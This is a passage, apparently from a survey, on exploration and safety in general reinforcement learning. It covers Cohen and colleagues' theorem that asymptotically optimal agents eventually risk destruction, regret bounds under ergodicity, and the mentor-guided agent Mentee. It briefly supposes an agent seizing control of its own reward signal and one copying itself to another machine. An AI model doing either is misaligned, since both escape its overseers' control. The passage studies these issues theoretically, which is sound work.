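None of these results bounds how long the agent will take to become nearly optimal. Leike had earlier judged that such a bound is probably impossible for so large a class, and the example of the risky action shows why. Before step n, an agent cannot distinguish an environment in which the action starts to yield reward at step n from one in which it never does. If it never does, a strongly optimal agent must eventually choose the safe action almost all the time. So if the risky action starts to yield reward at some late step n, the gap jumps to nearly 0.5. Any time limit would have to be later than n, which can be arbitrarily large.

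Making the limit depend on the environment's complexity does not help. A short program can specify that the risky action starts giving reward at step 10^(10^10). No computable function of a program's length gives an upper limit on the numbers that programs of that length can produce.

The proofs contain some finite bounds, but these are far too weak to be useful. For Inq, the expected sum of ρ^(m+1) over all steps is at most m · η · (prior entropy)/w(μ). With three-step expeditions, a prior entropy of 20 bits, η = 1 and an environment with a 20-bit program, Inq could have a chance of more than 1 in 1,000 of beginning such an expedition at up to about 6 × 10¹⁹ steps. These steps could be spread over any length of time. For AIQI with two actions and the settings above, the proof guarantees a gap of 0.1 only if the forecasts are accurate to within about 10^(−129).

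These figures come from worst-case proofs, and the agents may learn much faster in ordinary environments. Cohen and colleagues hope to bound Inq's regret in ergodic Markov decision processes. Lattimore and Hutter remark that in practice people usually care about more immediate behaviour, which asymptotic results don't describe. Guaranteeing good behaviour early on would require an assumption about how late the environment can change, because computability alone sets no limit on that.

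## What does the exploration needed for long-run optimality cost?

An agent can be optimal in the long run in every computable environment only if it keeps trying actions that look useless or even fatal. In their paper on curiosity and the cat, Cohen and colleagues prove that if such an agent cannot get close to full reward forever, this exploration leaves it, with probability 1, either destroyed or, in a technical sense, unable to destroy itself.

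### Why the agent has to try everything

Suppose a robot gets a reward of 0.5 at every step for staying on a plateau. If it jumps off the cliff at the edge, the fall wrecks it and its reward is 0 from then on, so staying on the plateau is optimal. But a second computable environment looks the same until the robot jumps, and then gives a reward of 1 forever. If the robot never jumps in that environment, it has a gap of 0.5 every time it stands at the edge. An asymptotically optimal robot has to do well in both environments, and it can find out which one it is in only by jumping.

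Cohen and colleagues generalise this in their *Try Everything lemma*. They define a *context* as a set of histories whose membership a program can decide, such as all the histories that end with the robot at the edge. The lemma applies to any context that occurs infinitely often, any computable deterministic policy π and any number of steps m. With probability 1, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will follow π for m steps in a row from that context infinitely many times.

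The lemma needs one assumption about the true environment μ, which Cohen and colleagues call *No Heaven*. Under this assumption, the value of the agent's policy eventually stays at least some fixed amount below 1. An agent that gets full reward forever has no reason to look for anything better. The assumption still allows full reward infinitely often. With a discount of 0.9, an environment that gives a reward of 1 on nine steps out of ten and 0 on the tenth never has a value above about 0.94, so it satisfies the assumption. If the zeros came only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the value between them would approach 1 and the assumption would fail.

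To prove the lemma, we call each completed m-step stretch of π from the context a *run*. For any n, we can write an environment ν that behaves exactly like μ until the agent has completed n runs and gives full reward from then on. ν is computable because its program only has to simulate μ, check the agent's actions against π and count the runs.

Now suppose that the agent has completed n − 1 runs and infinitely often comes within one action of completing the next, but never takes that action. It then sees what it would see in μ. At each of these moments, the best attainable value in ν is 1, since one more action leads to heaven. By No Heaven, the agent's own value in μ stays below 1 by some margin. Its value in ν becomes almost equal to its value in μ, because the chance that it will ever take the missing action goes to zero along a history in which it never does. The gap between the agent's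 value and the best attainable value in ν therefore recurs infinitely often, which contradicts strong optimality. So, with probability 1, the agent cannot be one action short infinitely often.

The rest follows by induction on the run's length, m. If m = 1, the agent is one action short of a complete run whenever it is in the context. The context occurs infinitely often, so the agent must make infinitely many one-step runs. Each of these leaves it one action short of a two-step run, so it must make infinitely many of those too, and the same argument extends to any length.

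The lemma shows that a strongly optimal agent that acts at random must keep exploring forever, although Lattimore and Hutter wrote in 2011 that a strongly optimal agent must eventually stop.

### From trying everything to destruction

Cohen and colleagues call an event *accessible infinitely often* if a decidable context occurs infinitely often and following a computable policy for k steps from that context always has at least probability ε of causing the event. The policy, k and ε must be the same each time, and ε must be above zero. For the robot, the event could be its destruction, the context "within five steps of the edge" and the policy "walk to the edge and jump". If at least half of all falls are fatal, ε is 0.5.

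Their Theorem 1 says that if μ satisfies No Heaven and the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then with probability 1 every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. If the event stays accessible, the lemma implies that the agent follows the dangerous policy for k steps infinitely often. Counting only runs that don't overlap, each has a chance of at least ε of causing the event, so the chance that it has not happened after N runs is at most

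(1 − ε)^N,

which goes to zero. If one run in a hundred is fatal, the agent has a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 runs and about 4 chances in 100,000 of surviving 1,000.

The theorem also covers harmless and welcome events, since the proof doesn't depend on the event being bad. Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave "destroyed" undefined. It could mean that all future rewards are 0, or that the agent's actions no longer affect what it perceives. Either definition might miss cases, such as an agent that sets up a copy of itself on another machine before the original stops receiving rewards. They suggest that a sceptical reader could instead count an agent as destroyed if that reader, shown its history, would very probably say it had been.

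Cohen and colleagues call an agent *incapacitated* if destruction becomes inaccessible to it. They admit that the word does not suit a chess program, which could never destroy itself. But a person or an autopilot that can't bring about their own destruction has lost most ordinary abilities. They give the example of mental hospitals, which know that a pen is enough to give a patient the capacity for self-destruction.

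The formal definition of "inaccessible" is looser than this example suggests. Suppose the robot's armour hardens with each fall, so that the first fall destroys it with probability 1/4, the second with probability 1/8, the third with probability 1/16 and so on. The robot then has about a 58 per cent chance of surviving infinitely many falls. The probability of destruction eventually drops below any positive ε, so destruction counts as inaccessible, even though the robot has lost no abilities and any fall could still destroy it. Cohen and colleagues concede that an event can become inaccessible for "esoteric reasons" that do not amount to real incapacitation. The theorem therefore leaves open a third possibility, in which the agent keeps taking risks but their danger shrinks quickly enough that it may survive them all.

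### What changes for weak optimality

Under Theorem 2, the corresponding result for weakly optimal agents, every event either happens or stops being accessible from any regular context. A context is *regular* if the share of steps at which it occurs stays above some positive number in the long run. A weakly optimal robot can refuse to jump if it reaches the edge only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, because a gap at those steps has no effect on the long-run average.

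Staying back from the edge may not save the robot. If the cliff is never more than five steps away, the robot could always walk there and jump, so the context can be "any history", which occurs at every step.

The published proof of this version seems to contain an invalid step. It shows that the agent cannot be one action short of a run at a fixed share of its steps, and then concludes that this happens only finitely often. But an agent could start a long run at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and always stop one action before the end. Its gap would be large each time it was one action short, but its average gap could still go to zero.

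The argument works for runs short enough to be worth starting. With a discount of 0.9, a heaven that begins with the seventh action is worth at least 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. If the agent's value in μ is at most 0.5 and it stops making seven-step runs, it has a gap of about 0.03 in ν at every visit to the context, so its average gap cannot vanish. With eight steps, heaven may be worth only 0.48, so the argument fails. For short runs, the same reasoning applies to asymptotic optimality in mean, so it covers Thompson sampling whichever of the two guarantees it has.

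### Why a trapped agent counts as optimal

An agent can be destroyed and still meet the guarantee, because asymptotic optimality compares it only with the best it can still do, as in the heaven-and-hell pair. At the bottom of the cliff, the best value the wrecked robot can attain is 0, which it does attain.

For this reason, *AIXIjs* (2017), a thesis accompanying a software demonstration of these agents, recommends taking asymptotic optimality "with a grain of salt". It also credits Leike with observing that, in an uncertain environment with traps, an agent can be asymptotically optimal only if it explores boldly enough to end up in a trap. Theorem 1 makes this precise and extends it from traps to every event that stays accessible.

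A robot that stays on the plateau forever also has a gap of zero in the true environment, so jumping gains it nothing there. It has to jump only because the guarantee also covers the other environment, in which jumping leads to heaven. To be optimal across the whole class, an agent must take risks in its actual environment so that it would also do well in the others.

According to *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021), theorists usually assume ergodic environments partly because a trapped agent counts as optimal. Researchers also knew that agents designed for sublinear regret in ergodic environments fall into traps in environments that have them. Cohen and colleagues consider their result more substantial because asymptotic optimality, a much weaker requirement than sublinear regret, is enough to doom the agent.

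### Exploring at a fixed rate

AIQI, the model-free agent from 2026, explores by taking a random action with a fixed probability τ at every step. It is only ε-optimal, so Theorem 1 does not apply to it as stated. The proof can be adapted if the agent's value stays below 1 − ε by some margin, because a heaven would then still leave a gap of more than ε between the optimal value and the agent's. The danger to AIQI also follows from a direct calculation, which neither Kim and Lee nor Cohen and colleagues make.

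Suppose τ is 0.05 and there are four actions. A random choice picks each of them with probability 1/4, so at every step each action has a probability of at least 0.05/4 = 0.0125, whatever the agent has learned. If some sequence of three actions is fatal, then each time the agent has the opportunity, it carries out the sequence with a probability of at least

0.0125³ ≈ 1/512,000.

If such opportunities keep arising forever, the agent destroys itself with probability 1. With one opportunity every three steps, the expected time until this happens is at most about 1.5 million steps, which is under two days for a robot that takes ten steps a second.

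If the fatal sequence instead has ten steps, the bound is only about 10⁻¹⁹ per opportunity. With one opportunity a second, the expected wait could be as long as about 340 billion years, so destruction is still certain in the limit, but that certainty has no practical meaning.

These figures are lower bounds on the danger, which depends on how close the agent's preferred behaviour takes it to disaster. If the highest-reward route runs along the edge of the cliff, one wrong action is enough, and random exploration produces that action at least once in 80 steps on average. A smaller τ reduces the danger. At one random action in 1,000 steps, the highest rate that Kim and Lee's theorem allows in the earlier example, the bound for three steps is one in 64 billion.

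Fixed-rate exploration is a particularly crude way to take risks, because the agent picks exploratory actions at random, without using anything it knows. Even if AIQI had learned from observation that falls destroy robots like itself, it would be as likely as before to pick the fatal step when it explores.

### How much the theorem takes for granted

The No Heaven assumption seems modest, since few environments offer near-maximal reward forever. An exception is an environment where the agent can seize control of its own reward signal and hold it at the maximum. Cohen and colleagues discuss the case where designers give an agent near-maximal reward forever and build it to recognise this. Such an agent could safely stop exploring, but they remark that this amounts to freezing its policy. They also say that Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq all try everything even when a heaven is reachable,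 so the assumption makes no difference for the known agents.

The theorem depends much more on the size of the class. In the LessWrong discussion *curiosity killed the cat and the asymptotically optimal*, one commenter objected that the class includes worlds where the laws of physics change tomorrow. The commenter argued that people know this will not happen, so they can do well without exploring so exhaustively. Cohen replied that people are only "pretty sure" of it, and that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction.

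Cohen's reply seems right, because the proof does not require laws that change. A lock that opens on the thousandth press obeys the same rules throughout, but someone who has pressed it 999 times has seen nothing happen. Excluding complicated environments would not help either, because the program for ν is the program for μ plus short descriptions of a policy, a context and two numbers. Even after a million failed attempts, specifying that the next one will succeed takes at most a few dozen bits.

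A class escapes the theorem only if it excludes environments where a dangerous action leads to a heaven. A class of ordinary bandits does this, since their reward probabilities never change. For a richer class, someone has to know in advance which actions are dangerous and be willing to assume that they are never worth taking. The robot could then stay on its plateau, but its guarantee would not cover the environment where jumping was right.

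The theorem also depends on infinite time. It doesn't imply that the agent will be destroyed by any particular time, because a strongly optimal agent can put off its risks for as long as its designer likes. For example, it could stay on the plateau for a trillion steps and only then start to act as Inq would in a new environment. This agent would still be strongly optimal, because the first trillion steps have no effect on the limit.

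But this is a weak defence of asymptotic optimality, because the promised good performance can be delayed in the same way. Anyone who disregards the danger because it lies in the infinite future should also disregard the guarantee. In practice, we would have to examine how a particular agent explores during its actual lifetime, as the calculation for AIQI does.

### Is it reasonable to stop exploring?

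Cohen and colleagues argue that a sensible person gives up on asymptotic optimality early in life. As a child, one of them wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could not settle the question and might be missing something enormous.

A Bayes-optimal agent can also give up asymptotic optimality. Suppose the robot on the plateau believes that jumping leads to heaven with probability p and to hell otherwise. Jumping is worth p and staying is worth 0.5, so the robot jumps only if p is more than one half. Asymptotic optimality requires it to jump eventually even if p is one in a million. AIXI may decide that further exploration is not worth the risk, and Cohen and colleagues comment that, given their theorem, "this seems like reasonable behavior". AIXI's failure to be asymptotically optimal, which had looked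 like a defect, may keep it alive.

In the LessWrong discussion, Wei Dai asked why the paper did not conclude that Bayes optimality is the better standard. Cohen answered that how much a Bayesian agent explores depends entirely on its prior. He agreed that such an agent balances learning and safety better than an asymptotically optimal one, but nothing ensures that the balance is right.

Leike and Hutter exposed this difficulty with their dogmatic priors. Refusing to explore is reasonable only if the danger is probably real, and the agent can check that only by taking the risk.

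Rohin Shah, who summarised the paper for the Alignment Newsletter, thought that some exploration can still be safe. Once an agent has a good model of the world, it can explore where it is unsure of the result but confident that no lasting harm will follow. For example, he may not like a new food, but he is confident that it will not poison him. This policy seems sensible for most purposes, but an agent that follows it never tests actions it believes to be fatal, so it is not asymptotically optimal. Its safety also depends on the model being right about permanent harm.

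Cohen himself is blunter: "exploration isn't safe. Don't do it." He would leave exploration to a person or another trusted party. When another commenter asked for a guarantee that was weaker than asymptotic optimality but did not just fall back on maximising expected reward, Cohen said he had no really good answer. His one suggestion was to require the agent to eventually do at least as well as a mentor who explores for it.

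## Which assumptions about the environment make strong guarantees possible?

An agent can have low regret if it can recover from every mistake it makes. The known theorems state this condition differently and add others. Some of the theorems cover environments far more general than a video game. But an agent usually has to make a mistake to find out whether it can recover from it.

### Why traps rule out low regret

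In the heaven-and-hell pair, the agent chooses between two actions, left and right, without knowing which one leads to hell. Any policy chooses left with some probability p, so its expected loss of reward per step is p if left leads to hell and 1 − p if right does. These two losses add up to 1, so in at least one of the two environments the agent's regret after m steps is at least m/2.

*Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (2016) points out that knowing everything about the problem except which door is which does not help the agent. The result gets worse with more doors. If only one of 100 doors leads to heaven, the policy must give some door a probability of at most 1/100, and if heaven is behind that door, the agent expects to lose at least 99 per cent of the reward. Regret still grows in proportion to time even if hell is not very bad. With two doors that lead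 to rewards of 0.6 and 0.4 per step, the agent would expect to lose at least 0.1 per step in one of the two possible worlds.

Therefore, no policy is self-optimizing in a class that contains both worlds. A class with traps can still allow low regret if the agent can recognise them in time, for example from a reliable sign on the door. Theorists have mostly used simpler approaches. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) names two: assuming that there are no traps, and dividing the agent's life into episodes. The usual performance measure for episodes takes as given any trap the agent entered in an earlier episode, so it excludes the same losses as asymptotic optimality does.

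### Bayes-optimal agents in ergodic environments

Hutter proved in 2002 that if any policy at all is self-optimizing in a class, then so is the Bayes-optimal policy for a prior that gives every environment in the class positive weight. Write L(π, ν) for the average reward per step that a policy π loses in environment ν, compared with the best policy there. Let B be the Bayes-optimal policy and σ the self-optimizing one. Then

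w(μ) · L(B, μ) ≤ Σ w(ν) · L(B, ν) ≤ Σ w(ν) · L(σ, ν).

The first step holds because no loss is negative, and the second because B has the smallest weighted average loss of any policy. As the lifetime grows, σ's loss goes to zero in every environment, so the right-hand side does too. Since the weight w(μ) is fixed, B's loss in the true environment also goes to zero. A bad prior can only slow this convergence. For example, dividing w(μ) by 20 makes the upper bound on B's loss 20 times as large.

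Finite ergodic Markov decision processes are such a class. (Many papers call these processes "communicating" and reserve "ergodic" for those in which every policy reaches every state.) Hutter's self-optimizing policy acts at random for about m^(2/3) of its m steps, estimates the transition probabilities, and then follows the best policy under those estimates. In a lifetime of a million steps, it explores for about 10,000, so it loses reward on at most 1 per cent of its steps by exploring, and its estimates have errors of the order of 1 per cent. The actual error also depends on a constant, which can be huge. For example, with ten states, two actions and transition probabilities of one half, Hutter's argument guarantees only about a 1 in 260,000 chance that nine random steps reach a given state.

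With discounting, the Bayes-optimal policy is strongly asymptotically optimal for these processes if the effective horizon grows without limit, that is, if γₖ₊₁/γₖ tends to 1. Geometric discounting fails this condition. The agent in the earlier example, with a discount of 0.9, gave up on the better of two arms because another try would have meant a loss of 0.025. With weights of 1/k², an agent of age 100,000 can try the arm it doubts 100 times using a thousandth of its remaining weight. The expected loss is about 0.00025, so the agent goes back to the arm.

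Lattimore and Hutter showed that discount weights of 1/(k(k + 1)) make even weak optimality impossible across all computable environments. The same weights allow strong optimality in finite Markov decision processes without traps, because these processes cannot change their rules after a million steps, whereas the environments in the proof do. The assumption therefore excludes changing rules and hidden information as well as traps.

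The agent's prior must also exclude irreversible mistakes, because AIXI with a dogmatic prior can fail even in an ergodic bandit. Hutter's result is for an agent whose prior gives such mistakes no weight.

Such an agent has no safe way to test this belief. A round trip between two states shows that they are connected, but the agent can learn whether it can return from an untried action only by taking it. If it has failed to return for a million steps, it may be in a trap, or it may not yet have found the way back.

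### How regret grows with the diameter

Hutter's theorem gives no useful figure for a particular lifetime. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, obtained one using the *diameter* D of a Markov decision process. The diameter is the expected number of steps the fastest policy takes to get from one state to another, for the pair of states where this number is largest. Suppose that whenever a robot falls off a cliff, a rescue crew carries it back up, which takes 1,000 steps on average. The diameter is then at least 1,000. If no crew ever comes, the diameter is infinite.

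Their algorithm, UCRL2, keeps a set of all the processes that are statistically plausible given its data. It picks the one that offers the highest average reward and follows a nearly optimal policy for it. Once it has doubled the number of times it has taken some action in some state, it recalculates. For S states, A actions and T steps, its regret is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

34 · D · S · √(A · T · ln(T/δ)).

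They also proved that for any algorithm there is a process of the same size and diameter in which its expected regret is at least

0.015 · √(D · S · A · T),

provided that S and A are at least 10, D is at least 20 times the base-A logarithm of S, and T is at least DSA. Both limits grow with the square root of T, but the upper one grows faster with D and S. Later work has closed this gap up to logarithmic factors.

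Take ten states, ten actions, δ = 0.05 and a trillion steps. Dividing both limits by T gives the average loss per step:

| Diameter | UCRL2 loses at most | Every algorithm loses at least this much in some process |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.0000007 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.0000015 |
| 1,000 | 6.0 | 0.0000047 |
| 10 billion | 60 million | 0.015 |

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no agent can lose more than 1 per step. Once the diameter reaches about 168, the upper limit on UCRL2's loss therefore guarantees nothing, even after a trillion steps. UCRL2 may still do well, since the worst-case constants may be far too pessimistic. The lower limit is firmer evidence. With a diameter of 10 billion, every algorithm loses at least 1.5 per cent of a full reward per step in at least one such process. This loss per step falls with a longer lifetime but rises again with a larger diameter.

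UCRL2 does not require D as an input, but its designer needs D to determine how strong the guarantee is. D can also overstate the difficulty, because a remote state counts even if the agent has no reason to go there. Theorists therefore often use the *span*, roughly the difference in total long-run reward between the best and the worst starting state for an agent that acts optimally. According to *Span-Agnostic Optimal Sample Complexity and Oracle Inequalities for Average-Reward RL* (2025), D can be larger than the span by any factor, and some recent algorithms have span-based guarantees without requiring the span as an input.

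No fixed number of samples is enough to estimate the span reliably in every process. For any number of samples, *Finding good policies in average-reward Markov Decision Processes without prior knowledge* (2024) constructs an ergodic process with three states and two actions in which that many samples are not enough to find a tight upper bound on the span. *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Weakly Communicating and General Average Reward MDPs* (2024) gives pairs of four-state processes that a given number of samples cannot reliably tell apart, even though one has a span of 1 and the other an arbitrarily large span. Both results allow the learner to sample any state at will, as if from a simulator. An agent inside the environment has a harder task, because it must reach a state before it can sample it.

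One part of the assumption is easier to relax. If the designer's list includes states that the agent can never reach, algorithms like UCRL2 assume high rewards there and keep trying to reach them. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) presents TUCRL, which avoids this mistake without knowing which states are reachable. It assumes only that the agent starts in a part of the process where it can get from any state to any other. By the two-door argument, no such guarantee can extend to processes in which the agent may leave that part for good by taking an action whose effect it doesn't know.

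### Recoverability in general environments

Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, found a condition that does not require a finite set of states. An environment ν is *recoverable* if, for a history h that leads up to step t,

sup over π of | E[V*(ν, h) under the optimal policy] − E[V*(ν, h) under π] | → 0 as t grows.

In other words, if an agent follows the worst possible policy up to step t and then switches to the best one, its prospects must be almost as good as if it had acted optimally all along, and the difference must shrink to zero as t grows.

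In a recoverable environment, an asymptotically optimal agent has sublinear regret. The agent eventually does nearly as well as any agent could from the same history, and recoverability makes that history nearly as good a starting point as any other. Leike and colleagues prove this result for every policy that is asymptotically optimal in mean, which includes Thompson sampling. Their theorem gives no rate, so it provides no figure like those in the table.

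The discount weights must also be positive and never increase, and the effective horizon must grow more slowly than the agent's age. Otherwise the agent could keep spending a fixed share of its life on exploration. Geometric discounting satisfies these conditions, but it makes recoverability very hard to achieve. Suppose the rescue crew takes 100 steps. With a discount of 0.99, a robot that falls loses 63 per cent of its remaining value at any age, so the loss never vanishes. With weights of e^(−√t)/√t, which Leike and colleagues suggest, it loses about 39 per cent at age 10,000, 5 per cent at age 1,000,000 and 0.5 per cent at age 100 million.

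Without recoverability, even an agent that knows its environment perfectly can have linear regret. For example, an agent might have to choose irreversibly between a reward of 1 per step for ten steps with nothing afterwards and a reward of 0.5 per step forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first option has a normalized value of 0.65 and the second has a value of 0.5. The agent therefore chooses the first, and after the ten steps its regret grows by 0.5 per step.

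Unlike Hutter's theorem, this one restricts only the true environment. A Thompson sampling agent can give positive weight to every computable environment, including those with inescapable traps, and its regret will be sublinear if the true environment is recoverable. If it isn't, the guarantee no longer applies, but the agent explores as before and may enter a trap. The agent cannot tell from a finite history whether its environment is recoverable, because recoverability concerns every policy and the whole infinite future, and an action it has not yet tried might lead into a trap.

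*Asymptotic Learnability of Reinforcement Problems with Arbitrary Dependence* uses a similar condition for undiscounted rewards. In a *value-stable* environment, the best attainable long-run average reward must remain attainable after any finite sequence of actions. Every countable class of such environments has a self-optimizing policy, even if the environments depend on the distant past. By Hutter's theorem, the Bayes-optimal policy for such a class is then self-optimizing too.

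### Optimistic agents with a finite list of environments

One can also shorten the list of environments the agent has to consider. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) assumes a finite list of deterministic environments that includes the true one. The agent picks the environment where it could earn the most reward and follows the best policy for it. If a percept contradicts that environment, the agent removes it from the list and picks again.

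Each contradiction removes at least one environment from the list, so the contradictions eventually stop. From then on, the agent gets exactly the reward that its chosen environment predicts. This is at least as much as the best policy could get in the true environment, because the true environment is still on the list and the agent chose the one with the highest predicted reward. The agent is therefore exactly optimal from that step onwards, even if the environment it chose is not the true one.

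This argument also limits the number of errors. The agent's value can be more than ε below the best attainable only during the last effective horizon before each contradiction. With a discount of 0.99, ε = 0.01 and 1,000 environments, the limit is about 460,000 steps. For stochastic environments, the agent rules out those that have become too improbable compared with the best remaining explanation. It then gets within any given distance of the optimum with high probability, but with no bound on how long this takes.

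A limit proportional to the number of environments is of little use when there are many. Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, improve it for environments built from *laws*, each of which predicts only part of what happens. If a machine has 20 independent switches and each can work in two ways, 40 laws generate about a million environments, and the improved limit is proportional to the number of laws.

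None of this excludes traps, and an agent can fall into one and still satisfy the guarantee, just as with asymptotic optimality. For example, the robot on its plateau might face either of two environments. Staying gives a reward of 0.5 in both, but jumping leads to heaven in one and to hell in the other. The optimistic robot jumps at its first step. If it lands in hell, it has made only one of the roughly 920 errors the theorem allows, and it is optimal from then on. Sunehag and Hutter acknowledge this problem and say that such limits are directly meaningful only if the environment is safe.

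They also describe a more careful agent, which first rules out every action that leads to disaster in some environment on its list and then chooses optimistically among the rest. A robot that follows this rule stays on the plateau, but the guarantee covers only what is possible without jumping. In the example with two doors, the agent would rule out both and have to reconsider them.

Experience can refute only one assumption in this group, that the true environment is on a given list of deterministic environments. If the agent's percepts contradict every environment on the list, it knows that the assumption is false. It can never confirm that the assumption is true, and it may discover the error only after the harm has occurred.

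### Is ergodicity a fair idealisation?

Recent theory often still assumes that every state is reachable. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) does so, and *Towards Blackwell Optimality* (2025) gives a reason. A learner has to explore everywhere, and it "should not be punished for ending up trapped in low-reward states". On this view, leaving out losses that no learner could have avoided lets theorists compare algorithms on what the algorithms can control.

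The assumption that the environment has no traps also holds for many tasks besides video games. A recommendation system that shows one dull article can show a better one next time. If the designer can undo any mistake, the agent doesn't need to check for traps, because the designer has already ruled them out.

Cohen and colleagues accept part of this defence. They say their theorem on curiosity justifies the ergodicity assumption in one sense, since it shows how bleak a learner's prospects are without it. But they think the assumption may have led researchers "entirely astray" in designing exploration for dangerous environments, because the assumption rules out catastrophes. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) make a similar complaint in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. A self-driving car cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly later. They argue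 that training in a laboratory where every error is reversible does not solve the problem, because a sufficiently general agent will meet unfamiliar situations after it leaves.

The critics have the better case wherever the ergodicity assumption might be false, because the assumption also shapes how the agent behaves. UCRL2 achieves low regret by treating whatever it has not tried as potentially excellent, which gives it a reason to enter traps if the environment has them. The defenders are right that no learner can be blamed for choosing the wrong one of two identical doors, but real dangers usually give some warning, and an algorithm designed for ergodic environments would ignore it.

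### Irreversible environments without a mentor

*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem, in which the average over many copies of an agent differs from the average over one agent's life. Its example is a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses one per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but passes through a crowd, where on each trip there is a 1 per cent chance that someone destroys the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip and the safe one 80, but a robot that always takes the direct route will almost surely be destroyed eventually.

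The mistake here is looking only one trip ahead. A robot that always takes the direct route can expect about 8,900 points over its lifetime, and the safe route yields more than that after 112 trips. An agent that maximises expected reward over a long enough horizon therefore chooses the safe route, provided it knows about the 1 per cent risk of destruction. If it has to discover that risk for itself, it may do so only by being destroyed.

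In their other main example, expected reward is also a poor guide at long horizons. An agent stakes all its wealth on each coin toss, gaining 50 per cent on heads and losing 40 per cent on tails. Its expected wealth grows by 5 per cent per round, but its typical wealth shrinks by about 5 per cent. After 100 rounds, a starting sum of 100 has an expected value of about 13,000 and a typical value of about 0.5. This effect depends on rewards that grow with wealth, so it does not arise in the same form when rewards stay between 0 and 1.

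Baumann and colleagues also weaken the usual ergodicity condition. They allow policies that enter bad regions and stay there, as long as every state is *escapable*, meaning that the agent can still get from it to the states that the best policy keeps visiting forever. This is more realistic than requiring every policy to reach every state, but it still excludes environments where a robot can be wrecked beyond repair.

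The two-door argument limits any future theory of this kind. An agent without help can have low regret in an environment with traps only if it can identify the fatal action from what it knows or observes before taking it. Plaut and colleagues sort existing approaches by how they deal with this problem. Most assume that every error is recoverable. A smaller group gives the agent enough knowledge in advance, such as an exact list of the actions that cause catastrophe, or a policy known to be safe together with periodic resets. The rest let the agent ask someone who already knows which action is safe.

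## What can be guaranteed in dangerous environments with help from a mentor?

An agent that can ask for help doesn't have to try unknown actions itself to learn what they do. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent called *Mentee*, which leaves all its exploration to a mentor, in the same paper as their theorem on curiosity. The mentor could be a person or an existing program that the designers trust, and it need not be especially good at the task. In the long run, Mentee does at least as well as its mentor and rarely needs its help. This does not make Mentee safe. Later agents have stronger guarantees, but these require stronger assumptions about the mentor or the environment.

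### How Mentee decides when to ask

Mentee has beliefs about its environment, in the form of the usual mixture ξ, and also beliefs about which policy the mentor follows. Both priors must have finite entropy, and the mentor's actual policy must have positive weight. At each step, Mentee hands control to the mentor with probability

β = Σ 1/(m²(m + 1)) · min{ 1, (η/m) · G(m, k) },

where the sum runs over every length m and every k from 0 to m − 1. G(m, k) is the information that Mentee expected, k steps ago, to gain from m steps of mentoring, and η is a constant. The factors 1/(m²(m + 1)) add up to 1, so β never exceeds 1. When Mentee does not defer, it takes the Bayes-optimal action, as AIXI would.

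Inq explores by a very similar rule, but it looks for the most informative plan, however dangerous. Mentee considers only what it would learn from watching the mentor act, so it never tries an action just to see what happens.

Cohen and colleagues prove two theorems about Mentee, for geometric discounting or any other discounting with a bounded horizon. With probability 1,

β → 0 and lim inf [ V(Mentee, μ, h) − V(mentor, μ, h) ] ≥ 0,

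where h is Mentee's own history. In words, Mentee stops asking for help, and any shortfall against the mentor disappears. Mentee may also end up doing better than the mentor.

The first theorem holds for the same reason that Inq's exploration dies out. If β did not go to zero, Mentee's expected information gain from its mentor would be infinite, but its expected total gain cannot exceed the combined entropy of its two priors.

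Once Mentee has nothing left to learn from the mentor, it can correctly predict how well the mentor's policy would do. Like any Bayesian agent, it also eventually predicts the results of its own policy correctly. It picks the policy with the highest predicted value, and the mentor's policy is one of the candidates, so it can't keep doing worse than the mentor.

### How Mentee can still destroy itself

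Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that only Mentee's exploration is safe. Mentee can still make a fatal mistake when it tries to collect reward. Suppose the robot on the plateau has a mentor who always stays there. If the robot's prior gives jumping a 60 per cent chance of leading to heaven, jumping looks better than staying, so the robot jumps without consulting the mentor.

Mentee treats the mentor's policy and the environment as independent, so the robot gets no warning from the mentor's refusal to jump. It learns that the mentor stays on the plateau, but it does not infer that the mentor has a reason to. If the jump leads to hell, the second theorem still holds, since the mentor could not get any reward from there either. Under the theorem, as under asymptotic optimality, past disasters do not count against the agent.

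### The gridworld test

Cohen and colleagues tested an approximate version of Mentee on a 10 × 10 grid. Some cells, all at least five moves from the start, contained dispensers that gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. Each cell had a 20 per cent chance of containing a trap, which imposed a penalty of 30 per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than Inq, BayesExp, Thompson sampling and the mentor itself. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 6.7 per cent of steps.

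Mentee's win over the three exploring agents is unsurprising, because they had no mentor and explored until they fell into traps. Its win over the mentor is more interesting, though a mentor that wanders at random is easy to beat. Mentee also had the advantage of assuming, correctly, that the mentor chose at random from some set of directions in each cell.

The prior probably explains why Mentee did not walk into traps while collecting reward. It gave each cell an equal chance of being empty, a wall, a dispenser or a trap. Entering an untried cell therefore carried a one in four chance of losing 30 per step, and the same chance of gaining at most 0.75 per step on average. An agent that maximises expected reward under this prior should avoid untried cells, and a plain Bayes-optimal agent, which the comparison left out, might never have left its starting cell. The mentor showed Mentee which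 cells were safe. The test used one published random seed, although Cohen and colleagues say other seeds gave similar results. It shows that the method can work when the prior already makes unknown cells look bad, but it doesn't test a case like the plateau, where the prior makes the fatal action look good.

### Treating the mentor's choices as evidence

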